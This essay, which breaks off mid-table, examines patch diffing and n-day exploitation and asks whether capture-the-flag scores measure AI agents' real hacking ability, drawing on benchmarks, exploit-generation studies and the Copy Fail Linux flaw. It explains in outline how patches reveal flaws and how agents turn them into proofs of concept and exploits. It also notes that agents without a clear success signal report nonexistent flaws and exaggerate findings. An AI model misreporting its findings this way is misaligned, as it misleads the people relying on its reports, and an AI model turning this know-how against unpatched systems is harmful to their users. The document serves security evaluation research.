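# Patch diffing and n-day exploitation: when attackers of real software work under capture-the-flag conditions

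## Security patches, known vulnerabilities and capture-the-flag tasks

A security patch is a change to a program that removes a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that lets someone break the program's security rules. The patch protects people who install it, but it also lets attackers compare the versions with and without the flaw to work out what the developers fixed. Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public or patched but still present on machines that have not updated, where n stands for the number of days since it became known.

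A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a hacking exercise on a target prepared for the purpose. AI developers use these tasks to measure how well their models attack computer systems. Critics often object that the tasks are too easy because the solver knows from the start that the target has an exploitable flaw. An attacker who starts from a patch also knows that a flaw exists.

### The life of a vulnerability

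Most vulnerabilities begin as ordinary programming mistakes and can sit in software for years. A flaw is called a zero-day while the maintainers do not know about it and no patch exists. If someone reports it privately, the maintainers write a fix, publish a new version and wait for users to install it. Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system, went through all these stages in the spring of 2026, and most of the dates are on record.

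The security company Theori found Copy Fail with an AI-powered scanning tool, according to The Record's *Nearly every Linux system built since 2017 vulnerable to ‘Copy Fail’ flaw*. The flaw arose from three changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the system, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Each change was unremarkable by itself, but together they let anyone with a basic account on a computer take full control of it. Theori reported the flaw on 23 March 2026. It then stopped being a zero-day in the strict sense, because the people responsible for the code knew about it. They did not yet have a patch, though, and many people still call a flaw a zero-day until there is one.

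Kernel developers committed the fix to the main public copy of the Linux code on 1 April. This made Copy Fail an n-day and opened the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and its installation on a given system. The fix protected hardly anyone at first, because most people get their kernel from a distribution, a packaged version of Linux such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, and the distributions had not passed it on. On 29 April the flaw became public knowledge, together with working attack code. CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity body, found in *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel as of 30 April. For four weeks, anyone who read the kernel's public code and recognised the change as a security fix had a head start on nearly every Linux user.

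It is unclear whether anybody used the head start. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026). The attack code had been published two days earlier, so the attackers may simply have run it.

The patch gap closes at different times on different machines. Ubuntu first sent out a stopgap that disabled the affected part of the kernel, at some risk to applications that depended on it, and then released fixed kernels. Ubuntu's *USN-8277-1* (2026), dated 19 May, is a notice of such kernels. Many Ubuntu machines install security updates automatically within 24 hours. But as Stanescu (2026) reminded users in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, they keep running the old kernel until someone restarts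 them, so they remain in the patch gap even after the fix is installed.

Open-source developers work in public, so it is normal for a fix to be public before the patched release ships. The Linux kernel's security team deliberately leaves the work after the fix to others. "Once it lands in Linus's tree, our role is over," the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote of the team, referring to the main copy of the code, which Linus Torvalds looks after. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Re: Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026) quoted his message and respectfully disagreed that this was the best the process could be.

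Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a shorter version of the same problem. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. The median fix was public for 19 days before the release that contained it. Mozilla restricts access to the bug reports, but anyone can read the changed code. Firefox is a good case for defenders because it downloads updates in the background, needs only a browser restart to apply them, and has recently moved its small releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

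Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so outsiders usually see a fix only when the update comes out, which for most bugs is the second Tuesday of the month. The patch gap for Windows is therefore almost entirely the time users take to install the update. That delay can be long enough for an attack. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant update.

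### Patch diffing with source code

When the source code is public, patch diffing can be as simple as reading a list of deleted and added lines. A small example comes from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce 1,507 past vulnerabilities in open-source software. The example concerns how GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program, handles MNG, a format for animated pictures. An MNG file consists of chunks, each with a type, a declared length and some data. A LOOP chunk marks a part of the animation that repeats.

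The fix changes one condition so that the program goes on to process a LOOP chunk only if `length >= 5`, rather than whenever `length > 0`.

A reader can learn nearly everything about the flaw from this line and the code around it. The flaw is in `coders/png.c`, in the branch of the function `ReadMNGImage` that handles LOOP chunks. The lines just below the condition show that the program reads the first byte of the chunk as the loop's level and then reads a four-byte number, so the chunk needs at least five bytes of data. The old length check also accepted chunks with one to four bytes, and the program then read past the end of the data in the chunk.

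Someone who reads the patch still has to build a file that triggers the bug. GraphicsMagick has to accept the file as an MNG image and reach the LOOP branch, and the chunk it meets there has to be short but not empty. Wang and colleagues print the record of an AI agent that built such a file without seeing the patch. The agent had a one-sentence description that named the function and stated that the program failed to check for a length of at least five bytes, so it knew about as much as someone who had read the fix. (GPT-4.1 produced the benchmark's descriptions by rephrasing the note that developers had attached to each fix.) The agent searched the code for the function, found the loose check, and examined the byte layout of a sample MNG file from the project's own tests. Then it built a tiny file of its own. The first attempt contained an empty LOOP chunk, which the old check rejected.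 In the second, the chunk held one byte of data, and the program crashed.

The GraphicsMagick flaw is among the easier ones in the benchmark. The benchmark's own crashing file for it is only 17 bytes long, and agents failed far more often on flaws that needed a long input. Its short fix is typical, however. The median patch changes one file and seven lines, in a median project of 387,491 lines of code, and patches often add a check on a size or a value. The largest fixes run to 40 files or to thousands of lines, which makes the one change that matters much harder to find.

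### Patch diffing with compiled programs

Software fixes usually reach users in compiled form, as operating-system packages, firmware or new releases of commercial software, according to *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that start from such updates. Compiling turns source code into processor instructions and discards most of what makes it readable to people, such as variable names and data types. A decompiler can reconstruct something like source code, but the result is harder to follow than the original.

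Attackers can still compare the two versions, but doing so takes more steps. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) describes a system that automates them. It extracts the program files from before and after a Windows update and matches up their functions to list those that the update added, changed or removed. A language model then uses the changed functions' names and measures of how much they differ to pick out the ones that look like security fixes. An AI agent examines each of these in both versions with a disassembler (a tool that prints the processor instructions in readable form) until it can state what the flaw was, whether an attacker could reach it and what harm it could do. Microsoft makes this easier by publishing files that match many function names to their places in the program, and a short advisory for each bug that gives its general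 type and severity.

A glance at the diff is enough to sort the leads in the GraphicsMagick example, but the step often takes more work because updates can change a lot of code unrelated to security. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) gave an AI agent compiled updates from Linux distributions and asked what each had fixed. Five were controls with no announced security fix, including an update to the image library WebP that changed 727 functions and one to the compression library zlib that changed 20. The agent did not invent a vulnerability in any of the controls, but it found the right part of the code in only 10 of the 20 genuine security updates.

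### From proof of concept to exploit

The agent's second MNG file is a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers a vulnerability, usually shown by a crash, and does nothing more. CyberGym checks PoCs automatically by running the file on the versions of the program from before and after the fix. It counts a success only if the old version crashes and the new one does not. A file that crashes both has probably hit some other bug. The check depends on sanitizers, extra tests that a compiler can build into a program to stop it as soon as it misuses memory. An ordinary copy of GraphicsMagick has no such tests, so reading a few bytes too far might well have no visible effect.

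An exploit is a working attack that uses the triggered flaw to gain something, such as administrator rights or the ability to run the attacker's own code. Xiao and colleagues consider producing a PoC one of the hardest steps towards an exploit, since whoever has one has found the bug, understands what triggers it and can trigger it at will. But crashing an image program gives an attacker very little. Turning that crash into control of the machine can take much longer, and some flaws never allow it.

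Mitigations are defences built into software that make a triggered vulnerability harder to exploit. Some place code and data at random memory addresses so that an attacker cannot know in advance where they are. Others, such as the sandbox around a web page's code, limit what an attacker can reach after a successful attack.

Security writers do not always distinguish the two terms. CERT-EU called the published Copy Fail code a "proof-of-concept exploit", but it gave an ordinary user full administrative rights, so it was an exploit in the sense above. The distinction matters most for statistics, because a count of vulnerabilities with a public PoC may include many that nobody has turned into an attack.

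### Capture-the-flag tasks

CTF tasks come from hacking competitions. The task's designer builds a target with a flaw, makes sure the flaw can be exploited, and hides a secret string, the flag, where only a successful attacker can read it. Competitors solve the task by submitting the flag.

For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular built ten websites, each with a vulnerability modelled on a real incident. One copied the mistake of a domain registrar that had left a folder of uploaded files open to the internet. An experienced human tester first solved all ten to make sure they were fair. The AI agents then received a site's address and were told to find a vulnerability and use it to fetch the flag. Models from 2025 solved nine of the ten sites, most for less than $1 per success and the rest for less than $10.

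AI developers and outside evaluators use CTF tasks as proxy evaluations, tests whose scores stand in for an ability that is expensive or dangerous to test directly, partly because the tasks are cheap. Nobody can responsibly let a model attack other people's servers as a test, but a prepared target harms no one, and evaluators can reset it and run it again as often as they like. The flag also shows whether the attack worked. This matters with AI agents because Wiz Research and Irregular observed that agents without a clear sign of success report flaws that do not exist and exaggerate minor findings. Developers can treat high scores as a warning and may use low scores in an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe to release because tests show that it cannot do the harm in question.

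The value of a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise as evidence about real attacks depends on how closely it resembles them. Wang and colleagues object that CTF tasks are designed for idealised settings, which often leave out the complications of real software. Wiz Research and Irregular acknowledge a similar limitation in their own websites, where the flag gives an agent a clear end point that real intrusions seldom have. A CTF solver also knows that there is a vulnerability to find and that somebody has already exploited it, whereas someone hunting for a zero-day in a large program does not know whether there is anything to find.

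The objection is therefore strong for attackers looking for zero-days. It is weaker for an attacker who starts from a recent security update, because the vendor has already confirmed that a flaw exists and the changed code shows roughly where. How much weaker depends on what the attacker still has to do after reading the patch, and on how much of that work AI systems can now do in the days between a patch's release and its installation. If they can do most of it, CTF scores are better evidence about attacks on real, unpatched software than critics allow, at least when the attacker starts from a patch.

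## The argument: what a patch tells an attacker and what it leaves unknown

The argument for giving CTF scores more weight has three premises and a conclusion:

1. CTF tasks overstate what an AI system could do to real software mainly because the solver knows that the target contains a flaw and has little code to search for it.
2. A security patch gives an attacker nearly the same knowledge about a real program.
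3. The remaining work, which is to trigger the flaw, exploit it and check the result, is much the same in a CTF task and in an attack on unpatched software.
4. CTF scores are therefore better evidence about attacks that start from a patch than about searches for zero-days.

Professional vulnerability researchers have made the first two points. In *Project Naptime*, Glazunov and Brand (2024) described an AI agent they built at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, and tested on a benchmark of small artificial programs. They warned against reading too much into its good scores, because a CTF-style challenge always contains a bug, whereas much of real research is finding where to look and working out what an attacker can control in a large system.

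Later that year, Google Project Zero (2024) gave the agent's successor, Big Sleep, recent changes to the SQLite database engine and told it to look for related bugs that nobody had fixed. The team reasoned that starting from a past fix removes much of the ambiguity of an open-ended search. Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw, though it was only loosely related to the change the agent started from. An n-day attacker has an easier job, because the attacker wants the same flaw that the patch fixed.

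### Five unknowns

Anyone who attacks a program has to settle five things:

- **Existence:** whether the code contains a vulnerability at all.
- **Location:** which part of the code contains it.
- **Trigger:** what input sets it off.
- **Exploitability:** whether anyone can turn the triggered flaw into a gain.
- **Confirmation:** how the attacker knows that an attempt worked.

| | CTF task | N-day with a source patch | N-day with only compiled updates | Zero-day search |
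|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Certain | Certain, once the attacker recognises the change as a security fix | Certain if the vendor announces a fix | Unknown for any given piece of code |
| Location | Somewhere in a small target | In or near the changed lines | In or near one of the changed functions | Anywhere in the program |
| Trigger | Unknown, but the target offers few ways in | Often clear from the new code | Often present in the new code, but harder to read | Unknown |
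| Exploitability | Certain, because the designer has tested a solution | Likely for some patches, never certain | Likely for some patches, never certain | Unknown |
| Confirmation | The flag | Comparison of the old and new versions | The same comparison, without checks that need source code | A crash or other visible effect, with no fixed version to compare |

Learning that a flaw exists can be enough to start people working on an attack. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, described two cases from July. Researchers had mentioned a flaw in Fastjson, a Java library, without giving the technical details, and other people produced working exploits before the full account came out. Much the same happened with a WordPress flaw called wp2shell. PentesterLab attributed this to how little effort an attempt takes, since finding the relevant change takes minutes and an AI model can explain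 it in seconds. The news probably led people to the patch, so these cases do not show how much knowing that a flaw exists helps apart from knowing where it is.

Glazunov and Brand came across a cleaner example in the benchmark's instructions for one group of tasks, which did not mention that the solver had to exploit a vulnerability. When they added a sentence that said so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 on the same programs, with 20 attempts per task.

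### A simple model

A rough way to see what a patch is worth is to multiply the chances of getting through four stages:

P(success) = P(exists) × P(located) × P(triggered) × P(exploited)

Each probability is conditional on the stage before it, so P(triggered) is the chance of triggering the flaw once the attacker has located it. P(exists) is the chance that the part of the program the attacker has chosen to search contains a flaw. A web browser almost certainly contains a vulnerability somewhere, but the one file an attacker is reading may not.

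The following numbers are invented. They describe one attacker, with the same skill throughout, in three situations.

| Invented example | P(exists) | P(located) | P(triggered) | P(exploited) | P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day search | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6% |
| N-day with a source patch | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10.8% |
| CTF task | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 21.6% |

The patch makes this attacker 18 times as likely to succeed, without improving the attacker's skill at triggering or exploiting flaws. P(exploited) is higher in the CTF task because the designer has made sure that a solution exists. The example assumes that half of real flaws are exploitable and that the attacker can exploit 60% of those, so P(exploited) for real flaws is 0.3. The attacker's CTF score is then twice their success rate with a patch and 36 times their success rate without one.

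The model also helps explain why attackers who give up too early miss real flaws. Suppose each independent attempt has a 10% chance of triggering a real flaw. Three attempts then succeed 27% of the time, ten succeed 65% of the time and thirty succeed 96% of the time. An attacker who is sure of the location should therefore keep going. Someone looking for a zero-day cannot tell a flaw that is hard to trigger from one that does not exist. If a function initially had a 5% chance of containing a flaw, ten failed attempts lower that to below 2%, and it makes sense to look elsewhere. An n-day attacker who began 90% sure should still be about 76% sure after the same ten failures.

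AI agents have had trouble with this part of the work. In *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, Yan reviews CVE-Bench, a benchmark of 40 serious flaws in web applications. Insufficient exploration accounted for 67.5% to 80% of the agents' failures when they had no information about the flaw, and for 37.5% to 55% when they had a description of it. The agents ran on models that are now old, so the difference between the two conditions is more useful than the percentages themselves.

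But real attempts are not independent. In one set of Glazunov and Brand's tests, GPT-4 Turbo crashed 32% of the target programs with one attempt each, 51% with ten and 55% with twenty. If the programs had been equally hard and the attempts independent, ten attempts would have crashed 98% of them. More attempts helped, but the remaining programs were harder. An attacker who knows that a solution exists has reason to keep trying, but that knowledge doesn't make every flaw solvable.

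### Checking an attempt at home

An n-day attacker can run the same success check that CyberGym uses for grading, since both the old and the new version of the program are available. An input that crashes only the old one has very probably hit the flaw that the patch removed. The computer scientists Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, gave this a formal definition. Let P be the old program, P′ the new one and φ a rule that classes what a program does as safe or unsafe. The attacker wants an input x such that

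φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

The test often takes seconds and doesn't need a person to judge the result. It also runs on the attacker's own machine, so the attacker can fail thousands of times with little loss and without alerting anyone.

Crashes are the easiest kind of unsafe behaviour to detect. Brumley and colleagues also studied one flaw that let outsiders read protected files and another that sent a computer into an endless loop. They had no automatic rule for either, so they had to check those results by hand. Passing the test yields only a proof of concept, so an attacker who wants an exploit needs another test for whether it achieves its purpose.

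Someone searching for zero-days can also watch for crashes. They have no fixed version to compare against, but they hardly need one because any new flaw will do. Being able to compare against a fixed version makes n-day work more like a CTF task, but the n-day attacker's main advantage over a zero-day hunter is still knowing where to look.

### Exploits from patches in 2008

Brumley and colleagues wanted to know whether a computer could turn a patch into an attack without human help. They relied on the fact that developers often fix a flaw by adding a check on the input. An input that fails the new check is likely to cause trouble in the old program.

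The paper's running example is a program that takes a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that much memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so a sum that reaches 2³² starts again from zero, and the program reserves far too little memory. The patched version checks that the sum is larger than the original number. Only the three largest of about 4.3 billion possible inputs fail this check. Random testing would almost never find them, but anyone who reads the patch can work them out.

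The system that Brumley and colleagues built did this for compiled programs:

1. It compared the two versions with an existing tool and listed the new checks.
2. It translated the instructions leading to each check into a logical formula that was true only for inputs that reached the check and failed it.
3. It passed the formula to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.
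4. It ran the resulting input on the old version to see whether anything unsafe happened.

The difficult part was deciding how many routes through the program the formula should cover. A formula based on a single recorded run was quick to solve, but sometimes no input could follow that route and still fail the check. A formula that covered every route could be too large for the solver. A combined formula followed a recorded run for the first part of the route and covered all possible routes after that. It worked for two flaws on which both simpler methods had failed.

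The researchers tried the system on five Microsoft programs and obtained what they called an exploit for each. The quickest took 28 seconds, including the comparison of the two versions, and the slowest took a little over six minutes. They knew of no public exploit for three of the five flaws. They concluded that defenders should treat anyone who has a patch as already having an exploit.

The result depended on several favourable conditions. The system handled only flaws that developers had fixed by adding a check, so it did not cover a patch that made a memory buffer larger. The reported times covered only the check that mattered, on the assumption that an attacker could try all the new checks in parallel on many machines. The system also counted any input that broke the safety rule as an "exploit". For three of the flaws, the first result was a crash, and to take control of the program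 an attacker had to repeat the attack until the memory layout happened to be right.

Within the month, the security company Errata Security published a sceptical reply, *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), which divides the work into five steps: finding the differences, working out which inputs expose the flaw, getting such an input to the vulnerable function, gaining control, and adapting the attack to different versions of the target. According to the reply, the new system automated only working out the inputs, which seldom took an expert more than a couple of minutes. Getting the input to the function was usually the hardest part, and gaining control could take days.

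That criticism is a little unfair to Brumley and colleagues, who did gain control of some programs, but it is partly right. When the flaw was in a shared library, a suitable set of arguments to one of the library's functions could count as an exploit in their system. A real attacker would still need a web page or file that made some program call the function with those arguments.

Errata Security, which reverse-engineered patches a couple of times a month, thought there was a good chance that somebody would have a working exploit for a major flaw within 24 hours of the patch. Fast attacks from patches are therefore much older than AI agents, but AI could change how many people can carry them out, how many patches they can cover and how much skill they need.

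Progress on automatic exploitation was slow for some time afterwards. Heelan's doctoral thesis, *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, notes that work before 2016 concentrated on one simple kind of memory error in programs such as file readers and network services. Heelan doubted that the same designs would work on more complicated flaws or on programs with modern mitigations.

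### Heelan's argument about exploit generation

Heelan (2026) returned to the subject after trying AI agents on it. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* argues that exploit development will soon depend mainly on how much computing an organisation can buy, rather than on how many hackers it employs. Heelan expects this of any task where an AI agent can search for solutions without human help and has a fast and accurate way to check them.

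Exploit development meets both conditions. The attacker can set up a copy of the target with the usual tools and test whether the exploit does what it is meant to do. For example, if the exploit should make a program open a network connection that it normally cannot open, the attacker runs it and sees whether a connection arrives. The agent can do the whole search offline and use only the finished exploit against a victim.

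Heelan tested the idea on QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, using a flaw that an AI agent had found earlier. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to exploit the flaw in six scenarios with different goals and mitigations, and they produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most solutions took less than an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including Heelan's parallel runs.

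The QuickJS flaw was a zero-day, but the agents' position was closer to that of an n-day attacker because Heelan had told them to exploit a particular vulnerability. The experiment therefore supports the view that the later stages can be automated. As Heelan acknowledges, it is weaker evidence about large targets, because QuickJS has about a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times simpler. The agents also got past mitigations by using known gaps in them, as human exploit developers usually do.

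Heelan is more cautious about the work an attacker does once inside a network. An agent cannot rehearse all of that work offline, and a single mistake may alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan also considers CTF tasks and old vulnerabilities uninformative about finding and exploiting zero-days in hard targets. That view is compatible with the argument about patches because the argument concerns attackers who do not have to find the flaw.

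### Patched flaws that nobody can exploit

The argument's weakest point is that a patch, unlike a CTF task, does not guarantee that an exploit exists. A CTF designer has solved the task, so an agent that fails knows that its attempt was at fault. Software developers fix suspicious code without first proving that it is dangerous, and some of it is harmless.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common this is. Two security experts manually audited 200 code changes from widely used research datasets, and a third settled disagreements. Among changes labelled as security fixes that had a CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), the experts agreed with the label 91% of the time. Among those without one, only 29% fixed something that looked reasonably exploitable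 in context. The figure rose to 67% when the experts also accepted changes that only resembled security fixes.

One change to the web cache Varnish shows how this happens. The old code cleared too small an area of memory, which can be a serious mistake. But in Varnish, other code always overwrote the whole area before using it, so the mistake had no effect.

An attacker who chooses patches with CVE numbers is therefore nearly in the position the argument describes. An attacker who works from unannounced changes may follow the advice to keep trying and spend many hours on a flaw that was never exploitable. Even the 91% figure is based on expert judgement rather than working exploits. Some benchmarks built from real flaws may have the same problem, since their makers cannot always show that each flaw is exploitable.

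### Silent and bundled fixes

An attacker who waits for a CVE number loses time. Loose and colleagues cite an earlier finding that public advisories appear a median of 25 days after the patched release, and many fixes never get one. *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case, CVE-2024-11680, whose fix was public in May 2023 but whose CVE entry did not appear until November 2024, when many systems were still unpatched. *using ai to discover silently patch vulnerabilities in open source* (2025), a talk at a San Francisco security conference, describes a search in which AI models read public changelogs and engineers checked the results. It found more than 600 vulnerabilities that developers had fixed, most of which nobody had reported.

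To use the head start, an attacker has to pick out security fixes from all the other changes to a program. Loose and colleagues trained 270 AI models to do this, using more than 180,000 changes. The models relied heavily on the developers' written descriptions of the changes. One model did almost as well with the description alone as with both the description and the code, but much worse with the code alone. When developers fix a flaw silently, they leave out of the description the words that would help identify the fix.

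When the models had only the code and could raise false alarms on at most 0.5% of harmless changes, they all missed at least 80% of the security fixes. The limit is strict because security fixes are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 changes are security fixes, a model at this limit would raise about five false alarms and catch at most two fixes. Han and colleagues' agent with the lowest false-alarm rate, based on GPT-4o, flagged 14.4% of harmless changes, which would mean about 143 false alarms in the same 1,000 changes. Its reported precision of 86% is much higher than it would be in this example because about a third of the patches in the source dataset were security fixes.

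These results are weaker evidence about current attackers than they seem. Most of the models classified a change without exploring the rest of the program, and more than half of the CVE-listed fixes that the largest model missed had no decisive evidence in the changed lines. An agent that can read the surrounding code might do better. Loose and colleagues tried newer models but could not test them fairly, because Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly recognised old fixes and replied with their CVE numbers.

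Missing 80% of the fixes that affect an organisation's software is a failure for a defender, who wants to catch them all, but an attacker may need only one good flaw. False alarms also matter less to an attacker who can have an agent check each candidate by looking for an input that crashes the old version but not the new one.

A cheap monitoring tool has already proved useful despite only partial success. *Discovering Negative-Days with LLM Workflows* (2026) describes the tool, which the security researcher Spaceraccoon built to send each new change in ten open-source projects to an AI model. Early versions flagged many bugs that were not exploitable, so Spaceraccoon told the model to flag a change only if it could also write a concrete proof of concept.

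Three months later the tool had produced 152 findings, according to Spaceraccoon's *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert* (2026). Of these, 47 matched published CVE entries, an AI agent judged another 64 to be genuine, and 41 were false positives. The tool found 35 of the 47 before their CVE entries came out, by two days on average and by almost 27 days in one case. It cost about $5 a week to run. Spaceraccoon does not report how many fixes the tool missed, and agrees that it works best when the developers' description reveals the flaw.

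*AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (Jeff Kaufman, 2026) describes a case from Linux development in May 2026. Hyunwoo Kim found that the fixes for Copy Fail were insufficient and followed the usual practice of posting a further fix openly while telling only a closed list of engineers why it mattered. Somebody else noticed the change, understood it and made the flaw public. Kaufman then gave the fix to three AI models, and all three identified it as a security fix when they had the full entry. When given only the changed lines, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated it as certain to be a security fix, ChatGPT as likely and Claude Opus 4.7 as unlikely. Kaufman ran each test once and included no harmless changes for comparison, so the results are an illustration and don't measure how reliably the models identify security fixes.

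Bundled fixes are more of a problem with compiled software. Open-source developers usually make each fix separately, though they may not say that it concerns security. Commercial vendors usually announce the flaw but ship the fix in an update with other changes. In one of Brumley and colleagues' five cases, the update changed 21 functions and added five more. They had the system start with the functions that had changed least, and the right check was the third it tried in that case and the first in the other four.

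Some patches add several checks that matter only in combination. Brumley and colleagues' system analyzed one check at a time, so it could miss a flaw that required an input to fail two of them. An AI agent that reads the code is not limited to one check at a time, but it can still miss the change that matters, as the agent in *Patch2Vuln* often did.

### How uncertain zero-day search still is

The contrast between n-days and zero-days also depends on new flaws being hard to find, and AI is making that easier. In 2024 Google Project Zero thought that a fuzzer, a program that feeds software random or altered inputs, would probably do at least as well as the AI agent Big Sleep if it were built for the particular target. Google Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* later reported that Big Sleep had found 45 vulnerabilities in JavaScript engines in six months, against 37 for the fuzzer Fuzzilli. According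 to LWN's *Firefox: The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found.

Different groups are also finding the same flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote that Linux kernel developers were receiving duplicate reports of a bug within the few days it took to merge a fix. In the case Kaufman describes, a second researcher independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim did.

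If this continues, a patch will give an attacker less of an advantage. In the invented example, if AI raised the zero-day hunter's P(exists) to 1 and P(located) to 0.5, the hunter's chance of success would rise from 0.6% to 6%. An attacker with a patch would then be less than twice as likely to succeed, instead of 18 times as likely. CTF scores would also become more informative about zero-day attacks, while remaining at least as informative about n-day attacks, where the patch would still save the attacker the search.

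## Experiments that vary how much the agent is told

In the last section's invented example, an attacker was 18 times as likely to succeed with a patch as without one. Researchers can estimate the real figure by testing an AI agent on the same targets with and without information about the flaw. Most have given the agent a short written description instead of a patch. For a simple fix, the description reveals about as much as the patch, as in the GraphicsMagick example.

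### With and without a description

The best-known result comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known vulnerabilities in real software. The agent exploited 87% of them when given the public description of each flaw, but 7% without the descriptions. The other models tested exploited none, even with the descriptions.

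These percentages correspond to 13 of the 15 flaws exploited with a description and one without. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but the sample is too small to estimate the ratio precisely. If GPT-4 had exploited one more flaw without a description, that would have halved the ratio from 13 to 6.5.

Some of the same researchers then made the comparison on a larger scale in *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Yan reviewed. Its 40 flaws are all critical, come from open-source web applications and were published within a six-week period in 2024. The agent gets the address of a running copy of the application and a list of eight goals, such as making the site unresponsive, reading a secret table in its database or logging in as the administrator. It needs to achieve only one. The zero-day prompt contains nothing else, while the n-day prompt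 adds the flaw's description from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Neither prompt includes the patch. The researchers reproduced every exploit themselves, which typically took 5 to 24 hours per flaw, so every task has a solution, as in a CTF.

The first scores were low, and the published figures differ. The paper's current abstract gives 13% as the best result for agents based on GPT-4o, which according to the introduction was for five attempts with the description. The results section gives what look like older figures, 13% without the description and 25% with it. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that tracks results on the benchmark over time, lists the best results as 10% without the description and 12.5% with it, apparently for five attempts. If so, the description helped agents solve one more task out of 40. In what appear to be *CyberEvolver*'s figures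 for single attempts, agents did slightly worse with the description (7%) than without it (8%).

Grading errors found in an audit probably explain much of the disagreement. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a checklist for tests of AI agents. Applying it to CVE-Bench removed 33 percentage points of overestimated performance. According to *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang), the largest fault affected nine tasks in which the agent had to extract data from a database. The old grader passed the agent if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run it. Descriptions that mention this type of attack may have prompted agents to send the command, which would have made the descriptions look more useful than they were.

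### When the agent can choose its own flaw

One of the three agents in the CVE-Bench paper, AutoGPT, did better without the description of the flaw. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent, not designed for hacking. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and saw that, without the description, it sometimes found an easier flaw to attack than the one described.

The paper's example is a payroll system whose described flaw was on a page that lists payroll items. AutoGPT instead got in through the login form, which had a similar flaw and was the first thing any visitor would see. The example is weaker than it looks because, according to the paper's detailed account, AutoGPT had been given the description and ignored it. The benchmark's makers later repaired the same task because it let visitors open the administrator's page without a password. It is unclear how much of AutoGPT's advantage would remain after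 the repairs.

The explanation still makes sense for real attackers, who usually want to get into a system and do not care which flaw lets them in. It also affects how to read the other experiments, because a benchmark's scoring rule changes how useful the description looks. Accepting any successful attack can make the description look less useful, since an agent without it can look for the easiest way in. If only one particular flaw counts, that agent also has to guess which flaw the graders have in mind, which makes the description look more useful.

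Newer models have nearly exhausted CVE-Bench, even without the descriptions. *CyberEvolver* lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on 34 of the 40 tasks and without access to the source code. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, put GPT-5.6 at 93.1% on 34 tasks. They also ran their own comparison in November 2026 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it. They used it in three set-ups and gave it one attempt at each of the 40 tasks:

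| Set-up for GLM-5.2 | Without the description | With the description | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple loop of reasoning and acting | 50% | 85% | 14 |
| OpenCode, a general coding agent | 65% | 87.5% | 9 |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit, a team of agents | 97.5% | 100% | 1 |

In the third set-up, a planning agent proposes several lines of attack, other agents try them at the same time, and all of them share a record of what has worked and failed. The system also gives the agents notes written for each stage of an attack. Every row used the same model, GLM-5.2, so the improvement came from organising the search better. The description added almost nothing once the agents could find a way in by themselves.

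The last row calls for caution because the researchers were testing their own system, and a score of 97.5% leaves room for only one more success. The flaws also date from 2024, so the training data of a model released in 2026 may have included their descriptions. But the scores in the first two rows are far enough below 100% to show a real difference, and there too the description helped the better set-up less.

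### Four levels of information about the same flaw

CyberGym, the benchmark with the GraphicsMagick example, lets researchers add information in steps. Its success check accepts only the flaw that the patch removed. Wang and colleagues ran OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with GPT-4.1 at four levels of information:

| Level | What the agent receives | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|---|
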